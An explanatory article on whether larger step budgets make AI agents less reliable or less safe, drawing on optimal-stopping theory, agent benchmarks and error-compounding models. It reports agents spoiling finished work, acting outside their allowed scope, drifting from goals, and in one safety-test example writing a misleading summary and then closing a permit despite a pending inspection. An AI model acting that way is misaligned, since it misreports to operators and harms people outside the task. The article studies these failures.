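# Why larger action budgets can make AI agents less reliable and less safe

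## What an action budget is, and when a larger one can do harm

An action budget, or step cap, is the largest number of steps an AI agent may take in one run. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as opening a file or searching the web, and uses the result to choose the next one. Developers set action budgets to limit costs and to end runs that aren't making progress. A larger budget lets an agent finish tasks that need more work, but it also gives the agent more time to make mistakes and more chances to act outside the limits its operator set.

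Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a program that fails one test. The agent runs the test, reads the error message, opens the file that seems responsible, changes a line and runs the test again. Each action, together with the response it gets, is one step. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) count steps this way in *Termination Lag*, a study of agents doing this kind of repair, and give their agents 100 to 250 steps. Other researchers count tool calls, or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

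The model only produces text. The software around it, known as the harness, runs the commands, returns the output, enforces the cap and ends the run. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, includes memory and error recovery among the harness's functions, and finds that the harness often limits how long a task an agent can complete more than the model does. The agent can also end the run itself, either by submitting its repair or by making a safe stop, which means giving up or handing the problem to a person without having done harm. In a run that reaches the cap, the agent has done neither, yet *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) found that 79 of 102 agent-safety evaluations grouped such runs with failures.

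### Longer tasks, higher caps and longer runs

"Longer" can describe the task, the cap, or the run. Task length is the number of dependent steps a task requires, or the working time a person would need for it. A bug that requires changes in nine files, each relying on the one before, is a longer task than a bug in a single line, whichever agent attempts it. The cap is the number of steps the operator allows, which the operator could raise from 100 to 200 for the same bug. Run length is the number of steps the agent actually takes, and it can grow because the task is hard, because the agent repeats itself, or because it checks its work many times.

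A higher cap does not necessarily make runs longer. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a web-search agent a separate allowance of calls for each of its tools. When they raised the allowance from 30 to 100, the average number of searches per question rose only from 13.77 to 14.24, and most of the new allowance went unused.

Confusing a long run with a high cap also leads to wrong conclusions about what causes failures. Cim and colleagues cite earlier work in which failed runs were longer than successful ones, but the length may not have caused the failures, since an agent in trouble tends to keep trying. Measuring a cap's effect requires changing the cap while keeping the tasks the same.

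### Why spare steps ought to be harmless

There is a simple argument that a larger budget can never hurt. Let $V_K$ be the highest expected value that any stopping rule can achieve with a cap of $K$ steps, where a stopping rule determines, from what the agent has seen so far, whether to continue or stop. Every rule that stops within 20 steps also stops within 40. The operator who allows 40 steps therefore has all the old rules to choose from and some new ones, and the best of a larger collection cannot be worse:

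$$V_{K+1} \ge V_K.$$

*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter of Thomas Ferguson's textbook on optimal stopping, shows formally that the best value of a problem cut off at stage $n$ never exceeds the best value of the uncut problem, and that under a technical condition the difference shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The course notes *1B Optimal Stopping* show similarly that someone selling an asset, with the same offer in hand, never prefers to have less time left, because that would mean fewer future offers.

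One of the chapter's small examples shows that the effect of a larger budget depends on when the agent stops. An agent scores 1 if it stops at once, 0 if it stops after one step, 2 after two steps, and 0 after any later step. With a cap of one step, the best choice is to stop at once and score 1. With a cap of two or more, it is to stop after two steps and score 2. An agent that always works until the cap scores 0 with a cap of one, 2 with a cap of two, and 0 with any larger cap, even though it could still have scored 2 by stopping after two steps.

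The argument assumes that the agent can stop at any step and keep what it has achieved by then, and that unused steps carry no penalty. The result concerns expected value, so a sensible gamble can still end badly in a particular run. It also matters whose value the rule maximises. If an agent aims only to pass a test, but the operator also cares about other people's files, extra steps may improve the outcome by the agent's measure and worsen it by the operator's.

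### How a larger budget can hurt after all

The most direct explanation is that an agent continues past the best stopping point. In the example, the agent has a working repair at step 12, decides at step 25 to tidy the code, and breaks the repair. Cim and colleagues looked for this by saving the code after every step and later running each version against the official tests, which the agents never saw. In their main experiments, a median of 35 to 60% of the steps in successful runs came after the first correct version. In 1 to 8% of the runs that reached a correct version, the agent broke it and submitted a wrong one. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, the figure was 4%.

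*Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of loss among failed repairs. In five cases, the agent had written a patch identical to the reference solution and later destroyed it. All five patches passed when the researchers submitted them.

Some of the work after a correct repair is still worth doing. An agent that cannot see the official tests has to check for itself whether its repair is right, and Cim and colleagues found that tests and other checks made up 48 to 63% of the later steps. Given what the agent knows, the best stopping point is therefore often later than the first correct version, so the 35 to 60% is an upper limit on what better stopping could save.

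Knowing the budget might also change what the agent does, though the evidence is mixed. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), agents that had learned from feedback about their total and remaining budget generally used more steps and tokens when the stated budget was larger. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), where the budget is in units of cost, reports a wasteful version of this. On tasks that cheap evidence could settle, Google's Gemini bought expensive "deep research" in 1.4% of cases under the tight budget and 19.4% under the loose one. Part of that rise may just reflect what the agent could afford.

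*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a token cap separately from the effect of telling the agent about it. An open model was given small programs to repair, with 544 runs per condition. A cap that allowed about two attempts cut the success rate from 73.5% to 53.5%. Telling the agent about the cap made little difference. Compared with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, it lowered success by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 6.2 to a gain of 0.7. In a study by Liu and colleagues, however, accuracy rose from 10.3% to 12.8% when a search agent with a budget of ten calls per tool was shown how many it had left. But the display also included advice on how to search at each budget level, so the count alone may not explain the gain. The two results may also differ because an agent with room for only two attempts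 has little to plan.

Even a modest effect of this kind complicates measurement. Bouke uses the hazard rate, which is the chance that an event happens at the next step if it has not happened yet. If an agent's hazard rates depend on how many steps it believes it has left, a result at one cap does not apply to another.

Finally, the agent may misjudge its own progress. Dai, Wu and Zhu (2026), in *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?*, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra steer through simulated buildings with a budget of 100 steps. In one run, the model correctly described a doorway as not yet crossed while the system kept turning on the spot. The cap ended 29 of the 50 runs, and in eight of those the agent was already within the goal area but the harness had not accepted a decision to stop. *BAGEN* (2026) tests this judgement directly by asking models to estimate the budget they need as a range, or to declare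 the task impossible. It also counts false aborts, since an agent that gives up too readily loses tasks it could have finished.

A larger budget is not always harmful, even when an agent's judgement is poor. Liu and colleagues describe search agents that stopped early because they mistook a weak answer for a sufficient one, and extra calls neither helped nor harmed them much. Agents with good judgement leave the spare steps unused. In *CLASHarness* (2026), for example, Claude Opus 5 reached a 20-step cap in only 0.5% of rounds.

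### Two ways of counting success

Whether a larger budget appears to help depends partly on how one counts. If the agent's behaviour does not depend on the cap, the first 20 steps of a run with a 40-step cap are the same as a run with a 20-step cap, and some conclusions follow from counting alone.

Success within $K$ steps is the share of tasks completed within the first $K$ steps. A task that counts at step 20 still counts at step 40, so this share cannot fall as $K$ grows. *DeskCraft* (2026), a benchmark of professional desktop work, reports results in this cumulative form. Robot navigation researchers use a similar measure, "oracle success", which counts a run as a success if the agent enters the goal area at any step. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) treats a large gap between oracle success and ordinary success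 as a sign that an agent has trouble learning when to stop.

Final-state success is the share of tasks whose result is correct when the run ends. *EgoUseBench* (2026), in which agents carry out tasks on websites, measures it by comparing the site's final state with the requirements, ignoring any mistake the agent has corrected by then. A larger cap can lower final-state success because the agent may undo finished work. Of Dai and colleagues' 50 navigation runs, 31 (62%) entered the goal area at some point, but only 26 (52%) ended there. One of the 26 was 0.68 metres from the goal when its budget ran out, and its last decision was to move forward again. A few more steps might have taken it out of the area.

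*SceneActBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that act on three-dimensional scenes, scored saved stages of its runs at nominal caps from 10 to 150 steps. Overall scores rose by 12.0 to 27.7 points from the lowest cap to the highest. For one type of task, though, the change ranged from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 6.1, depending on the configuration. A cumulative count could not have shown that loss, because such a count never falls.

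An out-of-scope effect is a change outside what the operator allowed. The agent repairing a test might alter a shared configuration file that belongs to another team. Even if the agent restores the file later, the effect has happened, so a run that has had one by step 20 has still had one by step 40. The chance of at least one such effect can therefore never fall as the cap rises. Bouke obtains the same result from a sum with one non-negative term per step, since a higher cap only adds terms.

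All of this can be true of the same runs. Take 100 invented runs of the repair agent, examined at step 20 and again at step 40:

| Runs out of 100 | Cap of 20 steps | Cap of 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Finished at some point | 60 | 62 |
| Finished, then spoiled and wrong at the end | 1 | 5 |
| Correct at the end | 59 | 57 |
| At least one out-of-scope effect | 1 | 3 |

The runs in the last row may also appear in the others, since an agent can finish its task and still do damage elsewhere. With the higher cap, the agent finishes two more tasks but spoils four more. Success within $K$ steps rises from 60% to 62%, final-state success falls from 59% to 57%, and the number of runs with out-of-scope effects rises from one to three. The five spoiled runs are about 8% of the 62 finished ones, the top of the range that Cim and colleagues measured, so the example is somewhat pessimistic. The fall in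 final-state success also depends on the agent finishing few tasks late. If it had finished ten more tasks after step 20 and spoiled the same four, final-state success would have been higher with the higher cap.

These rules hold exactly only when both measurements come from the same runs. If each cap gets a fresh set of runs, the cumulative count can fall by chance. And if the agent knows the cap, even the rule about out-of-scope effects may fail, because an agent short of steps might take a forbidden shortcut that it would have avoided with more steps.

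Three mechanisms could produce the late damage in the table. In compounding error, the agent makes a small mistake, such as a wrong guess about which file contains the bug, and later steps build on it. In goal drift, the agent gradually departs from its assigned goal or constraints. For example, an agent that set out to repair one test may be redesigning a whole module 60 steps later. When a stopping rule is missing, the agent cannot reliably tell from what it has seen that it should stop, so it keeps working until the harness cuts it off.

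## What happens in experiments when only the step cap is raised

When researchers keep the model and tasks the same and raise only the step cap, some agents finish many more tasks and others gain almost nothing. In four studies from 2026, no agent's success fell by more than chance could explain. But two of the studies used a measure of success that cannot show a drop, and the other two could easily have missed a small one.

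### Large gains on long web tasks

The largest gain was in web browsing. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 200 long tasks on the live internet, most based on real people's browsing histories. In one task, the agent had to find ten knee surgeons in New York, confirm on each surgeon's own page that they performed the right operations, enter them in a spreadsheet and leave the pages open. Each task has a checklist of 3 to 12 requirements, and an agent succeeds only if it meets all of them. A step is one call to the model, which for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 always meant one action.

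Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of the tasks with a cap of 100 steps and 76.5% with a cap of 200. The authors also give the first figure as 86 of 200 tasks, or 43%, but the gain is more than 30 points either way. The success rate was 59.5% by step 150 and 67.0% by step 180, so it was still rising when the agent reached the 200-step cap.

The lower cap mostly interrupted useful work. It ended 39% of Opus 4.6's runs, and the agent completed 44 of the 45 easy tasks but only 12 of the 109 hard ones. Only 14 easy and medium tasks were left unsolved, so at least 50 of the 64 tasks gained with the higher cap must have been hard. Jang and colleagues also divided each run's checklist score by its number of steps. The average was 1.06% per step with the lower cap and 1.08% with the higher one, which suggests that the agent was about as productive in long runs as in short ones. The extra work was slow, though,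 and 100 steps took roughly 30 minutes and cost about $2.50.

Some runs still failed with the larger budget. On a task about planning a birthday weekend, Opus 4.6 spent 140 of its 200 steps comparing hotel prices and ran out before writing the summary the user had asked for. On another task, it was making progress by opening pages about clinical trials, but after seven or eight pages it switched to fetching the data with a script, even though it had plenty of steps left. The script didn't work, the document stayed empty, and the run met none of its seven requirements.

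The same increase did not help a much smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-9B. On 76 of the hard tasks, it completed one within 100 steps and no others by step 200, while Opus 4.6 went from about 10% to 64.5%. Only 10.5% of Qwen's runs reached 200 steps, and a higher cap could not have helped the runs that ended earlier. Qwen often switched back and forth between browser tabs without completing any part of the checklist.

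### How much a low cap hides

*CLASHarness* allows a closer comparison because six models attempted the same 600 tasks at three different step caps. In these tasks, the agent being tested receives conflicting information from other agents. For example, another agent might report that a new version of a program is healthy while a dashboard shows it failing, and the tested agent has to check the dashboard and restore the old version. The reference solutions take 7 to 18 steps, so even the lowest cap, 20 steps, is enough for an agent that wastes few steps.

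| Model | Success, cap of 20 | Success, cap of 30 | Success, cap of 40 | Runs ended by cap of 20 | Runs ended by cap of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.2% | 25.7% | 27.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.8% | 20.7% | 21.3% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.8% | 19.0% | 29.2% | 66.8% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.3% | 26.0% | 27.2% | 40.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 18.5% | 23.5% | 25.0% | 24.7% | 0.3% |
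| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.0% | 10.0% | 13.0% | 89.2% | 44.0% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash gained the most. It tends to investigate at length before it changes anything, so a cap of 20 steps often ended its runs before it had acted on what it found. At that cap it scored 7.5 points below its predecessor, Gemini 3.7 Flash. At 40 steps it scored 2.0 points higher, a lead that could be chance. Raising the cap to 60 increased its score only slightly more, to 30.7%, and just 3.3% of its runs hit the cap. That score is 3.5 points above the older model's at 40 steps, a cap the older model also rarely reached, and this lead is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.01).

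Testing the two models only at 20 steps would have made the newer one look worse. The same mistake could matter more in a safety test, where a low cap may make a model seem unable to carry out a dangerous task just because the runs ended too early. A higher cap can also reduce the cost per completed task. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, that cost fell from $4.44 at 20 steps to $3.50 at 40, then rose slightly to $3.71 at 60.

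Claude Opus 5's success rate rose by 1.8 points when the cap went from 20 to 40 steps, which is about one standard error and could easily be chance. The extra steps could directly account for at most half a point, because the cap of 20 had ended only three of the model's 600 runs. The rest is either chance or a change in behaviour, which is possible because the agents were apparently told their budget. For comparison, two sets of runs by Gemini 3.7 Flash at the same cap differed by 1.6 points (18.7% and 20.3%), partly because different models graded them.

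If an agent behaves the same way whatever the cap, raising the cap can only change the outcome of runs that the lower cap ended. The success rate can therefore rise by no more than the share of runs that ended this way. For Opus 4.6 on the web tasks, success could have risen by at most 39 points and rose by 32. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, it could have risen by at most 66.8 points and rose by 16.3 when the cap went from 20 to 40 steps. An operator can calculate this maximum from existing logs before paying for longer runs. How much of it the agent will achieve can't be calculated the same way, because that depends on what the agent was doing when the cap ended its run.

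Gemini 3.5 Flash had the most room to improve, since the cap of 20 steps ended 89.2% of its runs. Yet doubling the cap raised its success rate by only 10 points, to 13.0%. Even then, the cap ended 44% of its runs, and the model used much of the additional budget to reread files and repeat commands. Lowering its reasoning effort worked slightly better than doubling the cap. The results in the table all come from models set to reason at length before acting. With low reasoning effort and the original 20 steps, Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 13.5% of the tasks, slightly more than with high effort and 40 steps. Its main problem seems to have been getting stuck in loops, which the larger budget mostly prolonged.

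An agent can also fail before it runs out of steps. GPT-6 Astra, which was run only with a cap of 40 steps, reached the cap in 1.0% of runs but completed just 28.7% of the tasks. It often stopped before doing the final clean-up, such as releasing a file it had locked or handing the work to the next agent. Raising the cap further would barely help those runs, because the agent ended them itself before reaching the cap.

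### When more steps stop helping

Tripling the step cap from 100 to 300 added very little for one desktop agent. *DeskCraft* tested Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on work in professional programs such as the 3D editor Blender, with a cap of 300. The agent had completed 17.0% of the tasks by step 25, 34.3% by step 100, 34.9% by step 150 and 35.7% by step 181, and it completed nothing new after step 200. The gain after step 100 is small whether it was 13 tasks, as the paper reports, or the five to eight that a rise of 1.4 points implies, depending on which tasks were included.

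Kimi K2.6 gained more from starting again than from continuing. On a subset of the standard tasks, a single run succeeded 28.7% of the time, while at least one of six separate runs succeeded on 45.6% of tasks. The results for restarting and continuing come from different sets of tasks, and six runs cost far more than one. An operator would also need a way to recognise the successful attempt. Still, the comparison suggests that many of the agent's failures came from a bad start or an early wrong turn that it couldn't undo, rather than from a lack of time.

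Raising the step cap had even less effect on a simulated household robot. *Learning from Trials and Errors* (Hong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reviews its own actions and retrains itself during a run. It takes about three times as long per step as a plain version of the agent, so for a fair comparison the researchers also tested the plain version with three times its usual budget of 30 steps. The tasks involved fetching, packing and arranging objects across several rooms. The percentages for the four types of task work out at 15 successes out of 175 for the plain agent with either budget. It went back to the same places and repeated the same failed placements. The full method completed 33.65% of the tasks on average within the usual budget.

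The web and desktop results differ so much partly because the tasks and models differ, and no study has run Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 on the same tasks with the same range of caps. But Kimi K2.6, Qwen and the plain household robot all made almost no progress despite having spare steps, so they lacked something that more steps could not supply.

### Looking for a loss

Hong and colleagues report one case in which a larger budget appeared to hurt. In a separate experiment, a simulated robot arm had to fit 6 to 10 objects into a cupboard with compartments of different sizes. The full version of the agent, which retrains itself as it goes, scored 51.5% with a cap of 30 steps, 60.0% with 50 and 59.4% with 100. The score appears to be the share of objects the arm got into any compartment, so it measures partial progress rather than completed tasks.

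The rise from 30 to 50 steps makes sense, because the agent often ran out of steps before it had handled every object. The fall of 0.6 points afterwards is another matter. The authors give neither the number of test runs nor any error bars, but it is possible to work out how many objects they would have needed. If each cap had its own runs with $n$ objects, and each object's outcome was independent of the others, the standard error of the difference would be about

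$$\sqrt{\frac{0.600 \times 0.400}{n} + \frac{0.594 \times 0.406}{n}} \approx \frac{0.69}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With 1,000 objects at each cap, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points, nearly four times the observed fall of 0.6 points. For the fall to equal two standard errors, the robot would have had to handle more than 50,000 objects at each cap. It would have needed fewer if the same cupboards were used at both caps, and more if objects in the same cupboard tended to succeed or fail together. Without evidence that the test was very large, the fall is best treated as noise.

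Hong and colleagues suggest that a generous budget encourages aimless exploration and gives early mistakes more time to cause trouble. For example, a small object in a large compartment may later block the only space that fits a bigger one. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. They could have compared the cupboards at steps 50 and 100 of the same runs to see whether the agent had made them worse. Retraining is another possible cause, because this agent retrains itself during the run, so a longer run means more retraining. In the same paper, some training settings made the model give the same answer whatever it saw, and performance fell to 34.8%. Even a convincing drop at 100 steps might therefore be weak evidence about agents that do not retrain themselves.

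The two studies with the longest runs could not have shown a loss from raising the cap, because their curves are cumulative. In *DeskCraft*, a program checks the final state of the desktop, and the curve counts a successful task from the step at which the agent completed it. If the agent completed a task by step 60 and ruined it by step 90, the task would fail the final check and be missing from the curve at every cap, including 60.

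*Odysseys* measures success in much the same way. The grader, another language model, sees every screenshot and action in the run and decides whether the agent met each requirement. The people who checked the grader's work were also asked whether the agent had met the requirement at some point during the run. Some requirements concern the end result, such as leaving pages open, and a strict grader might notice if the agent had closed them. But the curve records what the agent achieved within a given number of steps, so it cannot fall. Jang and colleagues take its steady rise as a sign that extra steps bring meaningful gains. They are right that the agent finished more work, but the rise is not evidence that the work stayed intact.

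Their figures contain a hint that the agent kept working after it had finished. The cap of 200 steps ended 29 of Opus 4.6's runs. The authors calculate that if all 29 had gone on to succeed, the total would have reached 86.0%, or 172 tasks. The agent had already completed 153, so only 19 of the 29 can have been unfinished. Taken at face value, this means that in the other ten the agent had met every requirement and was still working when the harness stopped it. It is not known whether it did any damage in that time.

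*CLASHarness* could in principle have detected a loss, because its grading includes the final state of the files, but none of the six models scored lower at 40 steps than at 20. This is the best evidence here that doubling a cap doesn't seriously harm an agent's results, though it can't exclude a small effect. At a success rate of about 25%, the difference between two separate sets of 600 runs has a standard error of 2.5 points, so a true loss of two points would be hard to see. The totals also show only the net change. If a model finished 50 more tasks with the higher cap but spoiled 10 that it would otherwise have completed, the table would show a gain of 40.

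The earlier evidence would lead us to expect an exchange of that kind. Cim and colleagues and *SceneActBench* reported small losses, which the researchers detected by scoring saved stages of the runs. A comparison of overall success rates would hide losses of that size, particularly for agents that finish many tasks late. The losses would be most visible in an agent that completes nearly everything early and then keeps acting, but that agent also benefits least from a large increase in the cap.

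### Unsafe actions in longer runs

A higher cap also gives an agent more opportunity to do something it shouldn't, but a low cap is evidently not much protection when the agent can do it within a few turns. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models in 1,072 simulated workplace scenarios, with a cap of four turns. In each turn, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 played a user who pressured the agent, and the agent then used a tool or gave its final answer. GPT-5.4 also read the complete record afterwards and labelled the run safe or unsafe. On average, it labelled 47.1% of the runs unsafe.

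When a run ends can still make a difference. In one scenario, the agent helps process building permits and must not close a permit while an inspection is outstanding. In the first turn, it checks the records and finds that the fire inspection still has to be repeated. In the second, under pressure to keep the process moving, it writes a summary claiming that nothing prevents closure. In the third, it closes the permit. With a cap of two turns, the agent would still have written the misleading summary but could not have closed the permit.

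Jia and colleagues also reran 180 of the scenarios with a cap of ten turns to check how well their results held up in longer runs. The simulated user sends a new message every turn, adapted to what has happened so far, so a run that uses all ten turns gives the agent six more chances to act but also subjects it to six more rounds of pressure. If more runs turn out unsafe, the cause could be the agent's persistence, the user's, or both. A single unsafe action also makes the whole run count as unsafe, so the share of unsafe runs, like the count of out-of-scope effects, can rise with the cap even if the agent is no more likely to misbehave in turn ten than in turn one.

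To measure the effect of the agent's budget alone, researchers would have to keep the simulated user's pressure constant. They could let the user speak only in the first four turns under both caps, then see what the agent does with the remaining turns. They could also report the hazard rate of unsafe actions for each turn, which would show whether the risk per turn rises as a run gets longer or stays the same and accumulates over more turns.

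## How small errors compound from step to step

The risk of failure grows with the number of steps, even if the risk per step stays the same. Suppose a task requires $n$ steps, an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and one wrong step ruins the result. The chance of success is then $p^n$. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 10-step task about 90% of the time, but a 100-step task only about 37% of the time.

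To find the task length $H$ at which the success rate has fallen to some level $s$, set $p^H = s$ and take logarithms:

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

If each step succeeds with probability $p = 0.99$, the success rate for the whole task falls to 50% at 69 steps, compared with 693 steps for $p = 0.999$. To keep the success rate at 90%, tasks can be only about 10 and 105 steps long, respectively. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests understate progress. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a test of single steps, yet it makes the achievable task ten times as long. The same arithmetic works when task length is measured in human working time instead of steps.

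The $n$ in the formula is the length of the task, not the cap. If a task requires 69 steps, raising the cap from 100 to 200 leaves $p^{69}$ unchanged, so under the formula alone a larger budget neither helps nor hurts. The formula assumes that the agent's accuracy stays constant throughout the task and that the agent never repairs an error. Spare steps matter when either assumption fails.

### When the agent can repair its errors

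A programming agent that breaks something often sees a failed test and fixes the problem a few steps later. A simple model of this has two states, "sound" and "in error". At each step, a sound run goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, and a run in error returns to a sound state with probability $r$. In a long run, the two flows balance. If $e$ is the share of time in error, then $\varepsilon(1-e) = re$, which gives

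$$e = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + r}.$$

If an agent has a 1% chance of making an error at each step and a 10% chance per step of repairing an existing one, it spends about 9% of a long run in error. Without repair, the chance that it is in error is 63% after 100 steps and keeps rising.

| Steps taken | In error, no repair | In error, repair rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.3% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 8.2% |
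| 50 | 39.5% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.1% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 9.1% |

Repair matters most in long runs. At 10 steps the two columns are close, because the agent has had little time to fix anything. By 500 steps, an agent without repair has almost certainly failed, while one with repair is no worse off than at step 50.

The model only describes a run's state at a given step. Even with repair, 63% of runs have had at least one error by step 100, and some errors do damage that the agent cannot undo. Suppose that each step a run spends in error also carries a 1% chance that the damage becomes permanent, for example because the agent overwrites the only copy of a file. Reliability then declines again as runs get longer, and half of all runs are permanently spoiled after about 830 steps, 12 times the 69 steps it takes without repair.

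Agents repair many of their errors. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of pairs of errors within the same run, agents recovered from 56.8% of the later errors. They recovered from 76.0% when both errors were of the same type and 47.5% when the types differed. These percentages count errors repaired by the end of the run, so the repair rate per step can be much lower. For example, an agent with a 10% chance of repairing an error at each step would repair 57% of its errors if it had eight steps left after each one.

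In the study, agents recovered from 71.9% of their errors on average in successful runs, compared with 37.8% in unsuccessful ones. We can't use this difference to estimate how much repair raises the success rate, because an unrepaired error is often the reason a run failed.

### Errors that make further errors more likely

The assumption of constant accuracy can also fail. Sinha and colleagues tested it with a task simple enough to rule out poor planning or missing knowledge as causes of error. They gave models a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a number between -99 and 99. In each turn, which counted as one step, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

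All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best in this experiment, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Accuracy also fell as the runs went on when each update was checked against the previous total, so that an old mistake did not count again on every later turn.

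A model's accuracy could fall during a long conversation because of the conversation's length or because of the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, so length mattered. But accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors, with the conversation length unchanged. They call this effect self-conditioning. It may happen because language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and after a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer is a likely continuation.

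Length alone reduced accuracy less in larger models. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But they still became less accurate as the share of errors in the history rose.

Self-conditioning can raise an agent's error rate only once its history contains a mistake. If a single error ruins the task, as the $p^n$ formula assumes, self-conditioning therefore does not change the success rate. It lowers reliability in tasks where the agent could otherwise recover. In the two-state model, if past mistakes raised the error rate from 0.01 to 0.05 and left the repair rate at 0.1, the share of time in error would rise from 9% to 33%.

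Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did not show the effect. The accuracy of Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on was stable at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, or because they were trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a correct result rather than a likely continuation.

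Reasoning also let models do much more in a single response. DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers when it had to answer directly, while DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 managed over 100. The longest list that OpenAI's GPT-5 could add correctly at least 80% of the time had 2,176 numbers, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made roughly one error per 10,000 additions. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

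Other remedies were less effective. When the researchers told models to check their previous total before continuing, one family improved at first but then ran out of room for text, and the reasoning models made arithmetic errors in the checks. Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly.

Reasoning may not protect an agent as well on harder problems. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu et al., 2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10 to 20%. The new answers tended to repeat the structure of the old mistakes. Neither outside feedback nor a successful self-check removed the effect. A model adding numbers can ignore its old totals and start again from the list, but it has to read a failed solution to improve it.

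More realistic tasks show signs of the same problem. Sinha and colleagues read through failed runs that other researchers had annotated and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test for general assistants, resembled self-conditioning. The share was 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. These are rough estimates because it is often debatable which step in a run was wrong.

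### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

Researchers in robotics described a related problem long before language-model agents existed. In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded choices. The recordings cover only the situations the expert got into. If a program learns to steer from a driver who always stays in the middle of the road, it has no examples of how to get back from the verge, so one small mistake can lead to a series of others.

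Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that if a learner errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations its expert meets, its expected loss over $T$ steps can grow in proportion to $\varepsilon T^2$. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and the learner gets everything wrong after its first mistake. Over 100 steps, it has roughly a 10% chance of making a mistake, and on average about half the run remains when it does, so its expected loss is about 5 steps. Over 200 steps, both the chance of a mistake and the number of steps remaining are about twice as large, and the expected loss is about 19 steps.

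Quadratic growth in errors is the worst case, but it can occur. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In training it always receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own prediction. With an error rate of 1%, the paper's formula gives about 29 wrong items in a sequence of 100, compared with one if errors did not carry over.

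They also proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts for itself, the expert states what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains again on all the examples collected so far. After several rounds, it has seen the situations its own mistakes create. The expected loss is then at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the learner's own situations and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the loss grows only in proportion to $\varepsilon T$. But if a wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the quadratic growth returns.

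Later theory showed that errors often compound more slowly than this, even without interaction. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed performance in terms of the number of expert demonstrations rather than a fixed error rate per step. Their learners were trained with logarithmic loss, the usual method for language models, which penalises a learner for giving the expert's actual choice a low probability. They assumed that the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation, that the learner can represent the expert's behaviour, and that it uses the same parameters at every step. Under these conditions, the learner's loss in performance relative to the expert grows only linearly with the length of the run.

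They prove this by considering whole runs. Until the learner first disagrees with the expert, both are in the same situation, so the chance of a disagreement somewhere in the run is the same whichever of them is acting. This chance shrinks with more demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the number of steps. A disagreement can lose at most the value of the whole run, which grows linearly with $T$.

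The quadratic growth can still appear if the learner has separate parameters for every step. If the expert's choices are partly random, the number of demonstrations needed can also grow with the square of the run's length in the worst case. This second exception probably matters for language models, because they learn from text and code written by people who don't all make the same choices. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that loss did not increase with length once they had scaled the rewards to be comparable. Their results for generated text were similar but less clear.

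### How real runs decline

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) is the largest direct test of the $p^n$ formula among these studies, with 10,664 runs by nine models. It used four kinds of task: tracking account balances, following a changing variable, applying a series of edits to a string of letters, and finding the end of a hidden chain. The agent chose its own tool calls only in the hidden-chain task, where it had to inspect each link to discover the next. Mittal varied the number of dependent steps each task required, so the results concern task length rather than the cap.

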